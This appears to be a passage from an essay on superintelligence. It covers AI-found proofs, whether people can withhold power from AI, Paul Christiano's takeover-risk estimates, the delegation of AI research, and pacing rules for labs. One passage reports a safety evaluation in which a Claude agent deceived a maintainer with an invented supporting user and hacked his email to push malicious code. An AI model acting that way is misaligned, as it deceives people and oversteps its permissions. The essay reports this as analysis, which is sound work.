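In mathematics, AI has solved problems that people had not. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Live Science* reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was proved in November,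 also with AI.

AI has overturned assumptions in theoretical computer science too. The proof that Alman and Vassilevska Williams improved concerns two problems, one of which is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that the number of steps must grow roughly as the square of the list's length, but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that would save only about 1% of the steps, even with no other overhead. The result matters because researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems were hard. In November, OpenAI also settled how many operations the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, needs in the standard model of such calculations. P versus NP, the field's most famous problem, was still open in early December.

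A decline in human skill can't explain any of this. The best mathematicians had failed to solve these problems for decades, and in one case for more than a century, before there was any AI for them to depend on. AI had to surpass everything they had achieved with their skills intact, and that standard can't fall if today's mathematicians get out of practice. In the hospital example, this is like outperforming the doctors who never used AI.

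The comparison is unequal in other ways. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. An agent's hour isn't the same as a person's, but the agents together were more like a large research institute than a single mind. They had also learned from human mathematics, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The proof is no less of an achievement, but "more intelligent than a mathematician" is a loose description of it.

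These results also do not show that AI exceeds people at nearly everything, as a superintelligence would. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's agents failed at about 75% of the tasks that involved writing the code that serves the company's models.

The proofs gave AI no authority over anyone, because mathematicians can check a proof with a small program they trust, whatever system found it. They don't have to defer to a machine even if it is better than they are. Hospitals have no such program for checking a diagnosis. How safely people can keep authority over a superior machine depends a great deal on whether its work is easier to check than to do.

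### Whether people can withhold power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the debate about superintelligence should focus on power, meaning the ability to change the world, rather than intelligence. Intelligence gives a machine power only if it also has access to money, networks, weapons or people who follow its advice. People may not be able to stop machines from becoming more capable, but they can limit what those machines can access. Engineers already know how to give a program only the permissions it needs, monitor it and cut it off automatically when something goes wrong.

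They also expect companies to want such limits, because a poorly controlled system makes too many costly mistakes to be good business. People would trust a system with large matters only after it had done well on small ones. This is a more hopeful version of Dennett's staircase, in which each step is a test the machine could fail.

People don't always use the steps as tests. The Claude Code users with loose permission rules didn't, and neither did the hospitals that used the sepsis program. In both cases people failed to withhold power, but that doesn't show that people couldn't withhold it if they tried.

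Paul Christiano thinks people may soon be unable to control how much power they delegate to AI. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he developed the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and he recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In November 2026 he opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

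*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) describes a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He put it at about 10% for the next year alone (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

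Christiano also gives separate forecasts for machine superiority and loss of control. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If a takeover needs such a system, his 10% figure for a takeover implies that one would follow about 30% of the time (0.10 ÷ 0.33). This calculation is rough, because he gave the figures on different occasions and may have assumed different things about a slowdown. But it suggests that he thinks people have a fair chance of keeping control for at least a while after machines become able to take it.

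The figures are one expert's judgment, with no record of similar events to check them against. They deserve some extra weight because he used to expect development to be gradual and safe and has changed his mind. We still can't tell from them whether the true risk next year is 10% or 1%.

Christiano defines a takeover in terms of power, so he agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that power is what matters, but they disagree about whether people can withhold it from AI systems. Christiano's best example comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which Field (2026) describes in *'Sock puppets'*. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task, and the project's maintainer was blocking it. The agent invented a second user who supported the change, and it hacked the maintainer's email.

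Nobody had given the agent authority over that project. It tried to get effective authority by deceiving the maintainer, who held the formal authority. The usual advice to delegate carefully wouldn't have helped the maintainer, who had delegated nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that somebody had let the agent post code and reach other people's accounts, and that stricter permissions would have stopped it. That is a fair answer for this agent, but it gets weaker as agents become better at finding gaps in their permissions, and weaker still if useful work requires them to deal with the outside world. Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that people would have very little chance of controlling.

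Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, compared a person supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". He said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Human societies have more, since patients can dismiss surgeons and voters can dismiss governments full of experts. But a surgeon is at most a little more intelligent than the patient, so these examples don't show how large a difference in ability institutions can handle.

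In 2019 Dennett conceded that if engineers let AI systems learn and evolve instead of designing them from the top down, "we will not be in control", and people would not decide how much autonomy the systems had. This supports Christiano's argument, though Dennett thought the prospect was distant. Modern AI systems get most of their abilities through learning. People still decide which permissions to give them, but have much less say over what the systems will try to do with those permissions.

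### AI research as a delegated job

Good's intelligence explosion starts when machines take over the design of machines, and AI companies are now handing over part of that job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, a much higher rate than for writing the code that serves models.

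The researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't show that agents can do 46% of all research. The agents have improved more than the figures suggest if the researchers now hand over harder tasks than they did in March, and less if the researchers have learned which tasks the agents are good at.

A research project also needs many tasks to go right. Suppose a project has four tasks of this length, and success on each is independent of the others. The agents would have completed the project unaided about 0.3% of the time in March (0.23⁴) and about 4.5% of the time in October (0.46⁴). At a success rate of 90% per task, they would complete about 66% of such projects. People could therefore be needed on nearly every project for a long time, and then quite quickly stop being needed on most of them.

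As long as people are needed for some of the work, they limit how fast research can go. If a quarter of the work still has to go at a human pace, research can go at most four times as fast, however fast the machines do the rest. Keeping people in charge of some steps therefore slows a company's research, which gives the company a strong reason to delegate those steps too. Cutting the human share from a quarter to a tenth would raise the limit from four times to ten.

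The brake works only if people are really deciding. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, which must produce far more than one person can read carefully. A researcher who approves a hundred experiments in a morning is in the same position as the doctor with sixty results to clear. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development. That could be true of choosing goals even if agents make most of the decisions about method, as they do in ordinary programming.

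Safety researchers worry most about delegating safety research to AI. Patel reports Christiano's view that no current approach to aligning a superintelligence, meaning making it do what people ask in the way they mean it, has better than even odds of working. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during an intelligence explosion. This closely resembles Good's 1965 proviso that the machine should tell people how to keep it under control. But a system that was not under control might give bad advice that looked good, so the advice would be hardest to check when checking mattered most. Mathematicians can verify an AI's proof without trusting the AI, but nobody yet has a comparable test for a plan to control a machine more capable than its owners.

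### How long a company could hold back

Some developers are already withholding a little of this authority. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Staff can use that time to test the model before using it to help build the next one.

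If a new generation takes 180 days, a 14-day wait makes it about 8% longer, and probably less than that because older models can keep working in the meantime. If AI shortened the work to 14 days during an intelligence explosion, the wait would double the time between generations. However fast the machines became, a company that kept to the rule could produce at most 26 generations a year, as long as each new model had to help build the next. Adopting the rule now would therefore cause little delay, but the company would be most tempted to drop it when it began to have a large effect.

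Competition limits how much any one company can achieve. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of a rival that never slows down.

| What the leader does | Time until the rival catches up | Total delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 14 days to every 180-day generation | About 42 months | 3 months |
| Works at half speed | 6 months | 3 months |
| Stops completely | 3 months | 3 months |

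Whether the leader uses up its lead slowly or all at once, it delays the most advanced AI by three months. After that the rival is in front, and the leader's restraint no longer delays the most advanced AI. Stopping does the most good when the models are most dangerous, provided the company can recognise that moment. Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

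A lead gives AI companies time to pause, but theft could eliminate it. Patel explains that Christiano wants companies to stop working on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

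The table assumes that rivals ignore what the leader does, but they might slow down too, especially if their own staff are worried. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The same weekend, OpenAI said its agents were producing more than three days of research output for every human day (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The two announcements are consistent, because someone who believes that a company can't safely slow down alone may keep racing and still want a rule that slows everyone.

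A rule for everyone could delay the process for much longer than one company's lead, because the limit would then be the lead over whoever is outside the rule. But if Good was right that people need such machines to survive, or if AI is about to cure common diseases, more people would die with every month of delay. That is a reason to use the delay for work that makes it safe to continue, such as testing whether researchers can spot a serious flaw planted in an agent's experiment. If they can't, their company has already delegated more of its research than it can supervise.
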